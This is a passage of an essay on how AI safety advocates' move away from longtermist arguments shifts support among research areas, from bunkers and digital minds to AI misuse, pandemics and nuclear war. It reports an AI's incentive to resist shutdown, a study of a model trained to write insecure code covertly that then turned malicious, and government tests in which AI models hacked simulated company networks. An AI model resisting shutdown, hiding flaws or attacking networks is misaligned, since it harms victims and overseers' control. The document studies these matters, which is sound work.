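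Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether also concern people alive now. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Häggström had worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster, but by September Amodei was arguing for slowing down.

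Amodei and Bostrom agree that a pause is more useful late than early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) recalled that Amodei has put the chance of doom at about 15 to 25%. If the risk is 20% and research can halve it each year, the best delay in Bostrom's models is about two years, many times longer than Anthropic's six-week pause.

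A six-week delay is so short that the choice between moral views hardly matters. If it postponed every benefit of superintelligence by six weeks, about 7 million people would die during that time. On the present-lives view, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points. A longtermist would require a far smaller reduction, but the delay would be worthwhile on either view if it improved safety even modestly.

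Whether it will is less certain. One commenter wondered if Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have paused before the next anyway. Competition also limits what a single company can do. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Another commenter imagined that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic led and 60% if a rival did, in which case everyone would be less safe if Anthropic stopped alone. Those numbers are only an illustration, and every company in the race could make the same argument for itself.

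Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the more basic assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the danger acceptably small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If Mowshowitz is right, the starting risk is higher than Amodei believes and research will take longer to reduce it. Under those conditions, even Bostrom's calculation, which leaves out future generations, supports a delay of many years.

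## Which work loses support?

Effective altruists have worked on some projects whose main beneficiaries would be born centuries from now. These projects lose much of their justification if only people alive now count. Someone who takes that view can still support alignment research, and even some delay to AI.

### Refuges and recovery

Shulman and Thornley's main example of a pure longtermist good is the refuge, a large, well-stocked bunker for survivors. Even a successful refuge would save only a tiny share of the people alive when the disaster came.

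By a rough calculation, refuges are poor value if future lives don't count. Suppose the American government spends $16.5 billion over a decade on refuges for 10,000 people, all of whom would otherwise die in a global catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1.85% per decade, the refuges save 185 lives in expectation. Each costs about $89 million, compared with the $7 million at which Shulman and Thornley cautiously value a life. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, refuges that reduce the chance of losing them by only one in a billion save 10 million lives in expectation, at $1,650 each.

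Shulman and Thornley think a government could still pay for refuges if its citizens wanted them. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to uphold a moral commitment, even if they gain nothing else from it. The US Department of Justice applied this reasoning to its disability access rules, which it said would be worth their cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each. An American court also rejected an official measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people get from knowing that a wilderness exists. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley consider this enough to build extensive refuges, and it is about 4% of the yearly cost of their main package.

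Charities may struggle to fund such things because many people will give $5 only if everyone else does too, which a tax can guarantee.

The $5 is an illustration, and the evidence that people would pay it is weak. In the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, the share of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad rose to 77% when told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today, but agreeing with a survey question costs nothing. Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to raise this willingness to pay by making their case in public. Advocates who stop mentioning the far future give up the most direct way of winning money for refuges.

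Refuges have also lost support for a reason unrelated to ethics. A sealed bunker might protect people from a virus, but it would do little against a hostile AI searching for survivors. One participant in the discussion of *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* made a similar point about any catastrophe where someone or something deliberately tries to kill everyone. A longtermist who comes to believe that AI accounts for most of the danger therefore has less reason to build refuges.

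Even among longtermists, refuges were a small field. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, lists only one paper on them among its key works. Nick Beckstead wrote it in 2015 and was fairly sceptical. He found few disasters in which a purpose-built refuge would make the difference, partly because submarines, government bunkers and isolated communities already offer some protection.

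Other preparations for recovery would help many people alive now. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions, partly because he has more confidence in emergency measures against starvation. If research on emergency food saved only 1% of Rodriguez's 5.5 billion, that would be 55 million people. A donor who counts only present lives could therefore fund that research and refuse to fund a bunker.

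A good argument that research could save people alive today does not guarantee funding. In 2025, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that researches emergency food, appealed for donations to avoid cutting about half of its programmes.

### Precautions that cost too much

Some ordinary catastrophe prevention also loses support, because saving present lives is not enough to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, pay other countries to let it monitor their water for pathogens, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To afford all this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, which voters would not accept.

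Shulman and Thornley argue that losing these measures would increase existential risk only slightly, because the best precautions are cheap enough to justify anyway and the rest would reduce risk less once those were in place. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. A monitoring network that halves the second chance cuts the risk to 0.5%. Safer laboratory research that halves the first chance would have removed 0.5 percentage points on its own, but it removes only 0.25 once the network is in place.

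This argument is convincing for precautions against the same danger. It is less convincing for precautions against different dangers, since a pathogen network hardly reduces the value of an expensive measure against AI takeover. It also doesn't apply to a longtermist whose main aim is to make the future better rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

### Is existential risk work inherently longtermist?

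Many effective altruists have said that people can support work on existential risk without accepting longtermism. Critics within the movement reply that this is true only of extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so it is the only existential catastrophe that readily counts under the present-lives view. The others, such as permanently losing technology or settling forever on bad values, need not kill anyone, and people who call them catastrophes must already care about what humanity could have become.

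Permanent tyranny is a good test of this argument. Suppose a small group uses AI to seize power forever, and life under its rule is half as good as before. If people alive now have an average of 40 years left, they lose the equivalent of 20 years of life each, on average. Across eight billion people, that is as bad as four billion deaths. So people who care only about those now living have a very strong reason to prevent such a takeover, and the critics are wrong if they mean that only extinction matters on this view.

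Almost everyone alive today would lose the same 20 years whether the tyranny lasted a century or forever. To a longtermist, that difference accounts for nearly everything at stake. Concern for present people supports work to prevent the takeover, but gives little reason for extra work to make sure that later generations could overthrow the regime. Likewise, a sudden loss of technology would kill people through lack of medicine and food, but a slow stagnation might barely affect anyone alive now.

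Most people also care about their children and grandchildren, which makes up for some of the lost support. A defender of the plainer argument could say that most longtermist projects require only this concern, because nobody can plan usefully for events more than about a thousand years away. One person who replied to Barnes suggested that advocates talk about "caring for future generations". The phrase would appeal to environmentalists and would still distinguish between disasters that humanity recovers from and those it does not.

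### A future at 1% of its potential

The critics' argument is stronger for futures in which nobody alive today suffers. In Barnes's future, humanity reaches only 1% of its potential, yet people could live comfortably and never know what they had missed. A longtermist would badly want to improve that future, but someone who counts only present lives would find almost nothing to fix.

MacAskill has become the leading defender of work on this problem. In 2025, his essay series *Better Futures* was published by Forethought, a research organization that now concentrates on the transition to very advanced AI. *Introducing Better Futures* distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future, surviving this century's dangers and flourishing afterwards, and puts work on flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

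MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, approximates the expected value of the future as

S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is how good the future will be if we do avoid it. We can measure F as a share of the best future humanity could achieve. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. If we left those risks alone but made the surviving future as good as possible, the value would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second problem is 36 times as large.

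A donor also needs to know how easily money can change each number. In this example, an extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as an extra point of S, but survival would still be the better investment if a dollar bought more than eight times as many points of S as of F. Forethought concedes that flourishing is probably less tractable than survival, but also considers it more neglected.

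The result depends heavily on F. Someone who expects a surviving civilization to do quite well might put F at 90%. The largest possible gain from survival work is then 18 points, compared with 8 from making the future better. MacAskill's argument therefore relies on a pessimistic or very ambitious view, in which most futures that seem good to us fall far short of what was possible. Improvements also have to last, because a reform of today's institutions that fades within a century will have almost no effect on F.

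The proposed work includes better institutions, cooperation between countries, and rules for settling space. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the further example of ensuring that future people have the right moral views about digital beings. Warning parents that AI might kill their children is unlikely to persuade them to fund this.

There is still one way to defend such work on the present-lives view. If superintelligence allowed people alive now to live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's calculation, they would spend most of their lives in the future that MacAskill wants to improve. A participant in the discussion of Barnes's post thought advanced technology might make existing people's lives more than a thousand times better. On that assumption, the priority for present people is to survive until the technology arrives and then to make sure they benefit from it. Like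 Bostrom's argument, this defense depends on a very large number that nobody can check.

Attention to trajectory change grew while advocates were dropping longtermism from their public arguments. One commenter had accused longtermists of "seriously dropping the ball" on trajectory change because it was hard to think about. *Better Futures* was a roughly proportionate response, and in April 2026 the main effective altruist forum held a themed week on the series. This is evidence of interest among people who were already committed, but it doesn't show that much money or many staff have followed.

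### Suffering on a vast scale

Some longtermists worry less about whether future generations exist than about whether they suffer. A civilization spread across many planets could take factory farming with it, or run enormous numbers of conscious simulations with no concern for their welfare. Almost all the victims would come into existence long after everyone alive today had died, so they count for nothing on the strict present-lives view.

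Some person-affecting theories do count future people whose lives would be miserable. Many philosophers accept the asymmetry, the idea that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Someone who accepts it may think that extinction deprives nobody except the people who die, but that a future full of suffering would be terrible. Whether research on future suffering loses its justification therefore depends on which view replaces longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, published several papers on these questions, including one by Theron Pummer on future suffering.

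Research on reducing future suffering also fits awkwardly into a movement against near-term catastrophe. One reply to Barnes pointed out that helping humanity survive could make things worse overall if the future will contain more suffering than happiness. This idea would appall most people who join AI safety to protect their families. They can still cooperate with suffering-focused researchers on preventing hostile AI, which could both kill people now and cause suffering later.

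Some researchers in this area have found a subject whose importance doesn't depend on the far future. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing vast future suffering, co-wrote the well-known 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment." The paper describes a language model that was trained to write insecure code without telling the user and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Both people worried about cruel AI in the distant future and companies about to release a model have a reason to study this.

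### Minds that run on computers

Researchers who study digital minds ask whether AI systems could be conscious, whether things could go well or badly for them, and how people should treat them. The longtermist argument for this work rests on how many digital minds there could be. Bostrom estimated in a 2013 paper that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, but at least 10⁵⁴ years if most minds ran on computers. If nearly everyone who ever lives is digital, early decisions about how to treat digital minds could matter more than anything else.

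Another argument concerns the present. If an AI system running today can suffer, it is suffering now, and there may be a great many copies of it. Advocates of the present-lives view usually state it in terms of people, so anyone who holds it has to decide whether such a system counts. Even if it does, the view fits the problem badly because companies often replace their models. As with the farmed chickens in Lifland's comparison, most of the systems a new policy would protect do not exist yet.

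The work may also conflict with AI safety. Developers test models by deceiving them, retrain them when they misbehave, and want to be able to switch them off. If the models had interests, some of this might wrong them. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad describe ten such challenges in a paper listed by the Global Priorities Institute. Zabel was thinking of this kind of conflict when she warned about recruits who cared only about existential risk.

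Funding for work on digital minds has been uncertain. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed digital minds among them, along with wild animals, shrimp and other invertebrates. Another reader asked where the list came from, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the foundation. If the list is right, a loss of interest in the far future probably doesn't explain the decision, because the welfare of farmed shrimp is a present-day problem. Many people find all of these causes strange, and digital sentience is also unpopular in surveys.

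Research on digital minds still grew. The Global Priorities Institute lists about 15 papers on the subject, all either dated 2024 or later or still awaiting publication. One of them, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, had ten authors, including the philosopher David Chalmers. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare in 2024 and announced a research programme the next year. By then, millions of people were talking to AI systems, and people could wonder about the welfare of those systems without imagining the distant future.

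### Slow theory

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about a world that contains the system itself. Researchers want to understand intelligent agents in general before anyone builds a very powerful one. Much of the work looks like mathematical logic or decision theory, and it may take decades to become useful.

The shutdown problem is an example of this research. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Thornley, who worked on the problem at the Global Priorities Institute, proposes building agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent could prefer one outcome to another if it ran for the same length of time in both. It would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so it would have no reason to give up anything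 to prevent a shutdown. In a later paper, Thornley and four colleagues turned the idea into a way of training simple simulated agents, which is still far from a method for controlling the most advanced models.

The case for this kind of research depends more on timelines than on ethics, although the research is often associated with longtermists. Suppose a theory needs 20 years of work before it can make AI safer. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the theory will be too late to help anyone, whether or not future people count. If it arrives in 30 years, the theory is useful even if only people alive today count. Someone with 40 years left to live today would have only ten left to lose by then, while a longtermist would think almost as much was at stake as now. The choice of ethics therefore changes the value of the work by a factor of about four, which is a smaller effect than that of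 short timelines, which can reduce it to zero.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more than any other organization to develop agent foundations. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough. Its agent foundations team left later that year. The institute's leaders have not changed their ethics, and they still believe that everyone could die.

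Two things could restore the case for slow theory. A long halt to AI development would give researchers the time they need, which is one reason to support both a halt and theory. AI systems might also do the mathematics and finish decades of work much sooner. People would then have to check that the results addressed the right problem, because a proof about an idealized agent can be correct without applying to the system a company has built.

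### Two institutes close at Oxford

Research on several of these subjects lost its academic home within 16 months. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024, after 19 years. The institute said it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Oxford Times quoted Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, describing "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

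Bostrom also found the bureaucracy stifling, but added that the institute had "basically served out its purpose" because this kind of work now had much broader support. The forum user barkbellowroar, who quoted this statement, noted that most of the staff had already left, many with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it became a separate organization. All of these explanations come from the institute's side of the dispute. But the freeze began two years before advocates started to abandon the longtermist argument, so the change of argument can't have caused it.

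The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It gave no reason in its closing notice. Funding had become harder to find in its last years, but the institute had more than one funder, and nothing public shows that a shortage forced it to close.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also closed the team that compared causes within its work on global catastrophic risks. In practice, the team had mostly helped grantmakers with separate projects, and the foundation's leaders doubted that it would answer their most important strategic questions. A second team, which investigated big uncertainties such as how dangerous AI is, ended the same year when its members left for other jobs. Neither closure was a decision against longtermism. But Barnes had worried about a movement that could no longer notice when its priorities were wrong, and by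 the end of 2025 four groups that might have caught such mistakes no longer existed.

Some of this research is now starting again in London. The London School of Economics (LSE) says it has created a Global Priorities Research Group to study how individuals and institutions should use scarce resources. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, leads the group. *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, an LSE job advertisement that closed in November 2026, offers two four-year posts, ideally starting in September 2027. It describes the group's subject as the world's most pressing problems and does not mention the far future. Experience with the risks and opportunities of transformative AI is desirable but not essential. A workshop at LSE in December 2026 overlaps with the group's subject. Its programme, listed in PhilEvents'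 *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, includes transformative AI and how to weigh the effects of our actions on different kinds of minds.

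## Which work gains support?

Protection against the misuse of AI probably gains the most support from a focus on near-term catastrophe. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Few such attacks could end humanity, so a longtermist may rank them well below an AI takeover. If only people alive now count, an attack that kills ten million of them is worth preventing whether or not civilization would recover.

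The danger is also easier to believe in than an AI takeover. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new bioweapon with a model very good at biology and mediocre at everything else. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. People who doubt that any company will soon build a machine with human-level general abilities can still support this work, whereas people who fear losing control of AI usually assume such a machine.

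### What companies promise to test for

Developers have built much of their safety policy around misuse. In a frontier safety framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them. METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

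Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses a higher threshold if it can substantially help a moderately well-funded state's weapons programme. Each threshold requires stricter safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that 12 companies' frameworks covered in December 2025. Grouped by subject, they give these totals:

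| Danger | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

The companies word their categories differently, so the totals are approximate. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy", for example, could also belong in the fourth row. Still, almost every company had a policy on weapons and hacking, while only about a third explicitly covered loss of control, the concern that AI safety began with. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one reason to watch for AI that automates AI research is that it could produce systems nobody can control. The gap may also be closing, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on manipulation,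 misalignment and self-replication during 2025.

### From safety to security in Britain

The British government chose similar priorities for its own research body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute launched in November 2023 with a mandate to explore every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the later change in priorities a significant departure from that mandate.

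On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

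Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change more fully in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and he thought the change matched what the public expects of such an institute. Other programmes in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. Kyle still raised the fear of losing control of AI, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not safely ignore this.

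Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with announcing what it would no longer focus on. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* feared a pivot from safety to national security. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth is right, the institute gave up little existing research, but it lost a mandate to do more.

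The renaming only partly follows the catastrophe-centred case. Fraud and child abuse images are serious crimes, but a typical case is not a catastrophe. The government's examples all involve a criminal or a hostile state. The institute's remit therefore covers voice-cloning fraud but not a recruitment program that unfairly rejects Black applicants, even if the program harms more people. The government also had an economic motive, since it hoped that public confidence in AI would encourage businesses to use it. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

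### Breaking into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability show what kind of evidence becomes prominent when AI risk is framed around near-term catastrophe. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

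The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

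| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The institute's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

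The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, whereas a real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, the company said it could not rule out this rating. It later rated the model Critical, and the institute considered its own results consistent with that. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release.

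A government can act on evidence like this without forecasting anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defences immediately. Longtermists can use the same evidence, because a model that can break into a company for its user might also do so for its own purposes. But the test measures only what a model can do, and alignment researchers also want to know what it would try to do unprompted. That question is harder to answer with a success rate and a price, so institutes that have to persuade ministers may favour tests of ability.

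### Pandemics

Pandemic defence gains support because pandemics that humanity would survive now count too. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the extinction scenario accounts for 160 million expected deaths. The remaining 8% chance, of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but not everyone, accounts for at least another 80 million. A third or more of the expected deaths therefore come from pandemics that humanity would survive, and these pandemics matter very little in Bostrom's sum if the survivors recover.

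The reframing changes which measures look most attractive. Vaccines and protective equipment also work against natural diseases. Shulman and Thornley's argument for them from Covid-19 relies only on such a pandemic happening about once a century, so it doesn't require estimating the chance of something unprecedented. Other measures on their list are more specific to engineered diseases, such as forensic methods for tracing who made a pathogen. Shulman and Thornley would give more staff and powers to the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ord recommends a budget of $80 million a year for that body, which is low enough to justify on either argument.

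A good argument for pandemic preparedness has not been enough to secure funding. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, but Congress did not approve it. Covid-19 was still killing Americans at the time, so politicians could see the need without imagining a pandemic or caring about the distant future. By contrast, the government funded biodefence quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001. People may respond more readily to an attack than to a disease, which would help explain why governments have found AI misuse easier to take up than general preparedness.

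### Nuclear war

Nuclear war gains the most priority when we stop counting effects on the far future. Ord estimates that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years and nuclear war a 0.1% chance, a hundredfold difference. But the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5%, and Shulman and Thornley assume that one would kill at least 5 billion people. If we count every catastrophe of that size, AI is only twice as likely to cause one. Nuclear war therefore becomes fifty times as important relative to AI, with no change in the probability estimates.

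Both the probability of nuclear war and its likely death toll are uncertain. One set of forecasts puts the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century if it stays constant. Another estimate, for wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century. Not all of these wars would be full-scale. The death toll depends mainly on whether smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and some researchers doubt that it would.

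Shulman and Thornley's proposals include taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, reviving a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They expect their nuclear measures to cost no more than $10 billion over a decade, the same upper limit they give for AI. They acknowledge that experts disagree about what such measures would achieve, so a risk can deserve more attention even if donors don't have an equally good way to reduce it.

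If advocates had followed the new argument consistently, nuclear work should have attracted more money after 2022, but it is unclear whether it did. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, had announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. New donors would have had to replace its grants before total funding could grow. Researchers could test this fairly by comparing yearly totals from before and after 2022 and asking the new donors why they gave. Money would still be an imperfect measure of support, because taking missiles off alert costs little and is a president's decision.

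The little evidence from effective altruists points the other way. 80,000 Hours moved its strategy further towards AI in 2025, although Ord's figures would have supported a broader portfolio. Someone who now thinks AI is much more dangerous than Ord did could defend that choice. But an organization that adopts the phrase "global catastrophic risks" and then works almost entirely on AI has made only part of the change the phrase implies.

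### Does alignment research gain?

The longtermist and near-term arguments both support alignment research, so the near-term argument mainly adds supporters who had rejected longtermism. It also makes alignment compete more with work on nuclear war and pandemics. A longtermist could dismiss most of these disasters as ones humanity would survive, but someone who counts present lives has to weigh them against the risk from AI.

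Funding for alignment has nevertheless grown large enough to attract complaints. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It also mentions the Alignment Project, a British research fund whose backers include the AI Security Institute, which still funds alignment under its new name.

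Governments still spend far less on AI safety than the argument from near-term catastrophe would justify. Shulman and Thornley welcomed $20 million in AI safety grants from America's National Science Foundation in 2023. That is 0.2% of the $10 billion they would allow for AI work over a decade.

Researchers' output has grown much faster. *Whose Safety?*, which uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences, counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. *Whose Safety?* also shows what the 2,182 safety papers from those six years were about:

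| Main subject | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 11 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

The last four rows are closest to the catastrophes campaigners warn about, but they total only 28 papers, fewer than agent foundations alone. These figures understate work on catastrophes because companies and institutes often publish such work themselves, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy. The count also lists each paper under only one main subject, so a study of how to stop a model from helping with bioweapons might appear under red-teaming or alignment training.

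The popular subjects are also useful to companies selling AI now. A business wants its chatbot to follow instructions and resist manipulation whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe, so it is hard to attribute the growth to either argument.

An earlier review found even less connection with catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found through searches in November 2023. The most common concern was how systems cope with noisy or unusual data, followed by inadequate monitoring. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems resisting correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that presenting safety as a matter of human extinction puts off researchers who already do useful work on it. The result is partly due to their search terms, which included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align". *Whose Safety?*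 puts much robustness research in a separate class.

A funder focused on near-term catastrophe should prefer alignment research that could reduce danger within a few years, on models similar to today's. This includes red-teaming, better safeguards and monitoring deployed models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Interpretability is a less clear fit: it could help people detect a model that conceals its goals, but a complete understanding of how models work might take longer than such a funder is willing to wait.

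### Do present harms gain too?

People who study discrimination, surveillance or misinformation might expect to benefit when AI safety advocates start talking about risks to people alive today. AlgorithmWatch's main complaint about longtermism is that it multiplies even a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, so the result outweighs any harm to people today. Leaving out future people makes that result much smaller.

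Small harms to many people could then matter as much as a disaster. In a made-up example, biased medical software shortens the lives of 100 million people by an average of five months. They lose about 42 million years in total, roughly as many as if a disaster killed a million people who each had about 40 years left. On the present-lives view, these losses are about equally bad.

Most catastrophe policies cover only harm that is sudden or extreme. California's law counts only harm from single incidents. *Whose Safety?* gives the example of a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice, which would not trigger any safeguards under most company frameworks. Cohere's framework is one of two exceptions, and it covers harm from ordinary as well as malicious use.

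*Whose Safety?* argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake, not how severe it is. Only 11% of the safety papers in its count mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is partly due to its definitions, which usually place studies of social bias under ethics. But it also examined the wording of 254 papers about race, however they were classified, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that safety measures themselves cause harm. Filters for toxic language, for instance, can work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety team that leaves discrimination to others could easily miss such harm.

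Loi and colleagues make two further objections that do not depend on future generations. They think numerical comparisons favour dangers that are easy to model over harms to dignity or democracy. Repeated human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat, yet this possibility gets much less attention than misaligned AI. This objection is reasonable and also applies to the catastrophe-centred case. They also suspect that companies like to discuss remote dangers because these do not threaten profits. This is less convincing when the danger is close, since a Critical rating can require a company to pay for safeguards before it has a product to sell.

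### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics have often claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

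In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose slightly. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

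The experiments measured public worry, but much of the dispute is about money and staff. An institute has to divide its researchers' time between extinction and discrimination, even if people can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about discrimination. Years of news coverage might also have effects that five headlines do not.

Britain's AI Security Institute narrowed its remit, but ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew. According to *Whose Safety?*, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7% of all papers, even as safety overtook ethics in 2025. Ethics research might still have grown faster if fewer researchers and funders had chosen safety.

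Organizations can also work on both current harms and existential safety. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against the danger of human extinction from AI, grades the leading AI companies in six areas. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades current harms and existential safety separately, so readers can see a company's poor record on one even if it does well on the other.

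## How much of the change is due to the argument and how much to faster AI?

Between 2022 and 2026, AI safety advocates stopped leading with arguments about the far future, and many of them came to expect dangerous AI much sooner. Either change could move money and staff from one kind of work to another.

The table lists some of the work a person would favour, depending on whether they count future generations and when they expect dangerous AI.

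| | Dangerous AI in 30 years | Dangerous AI in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
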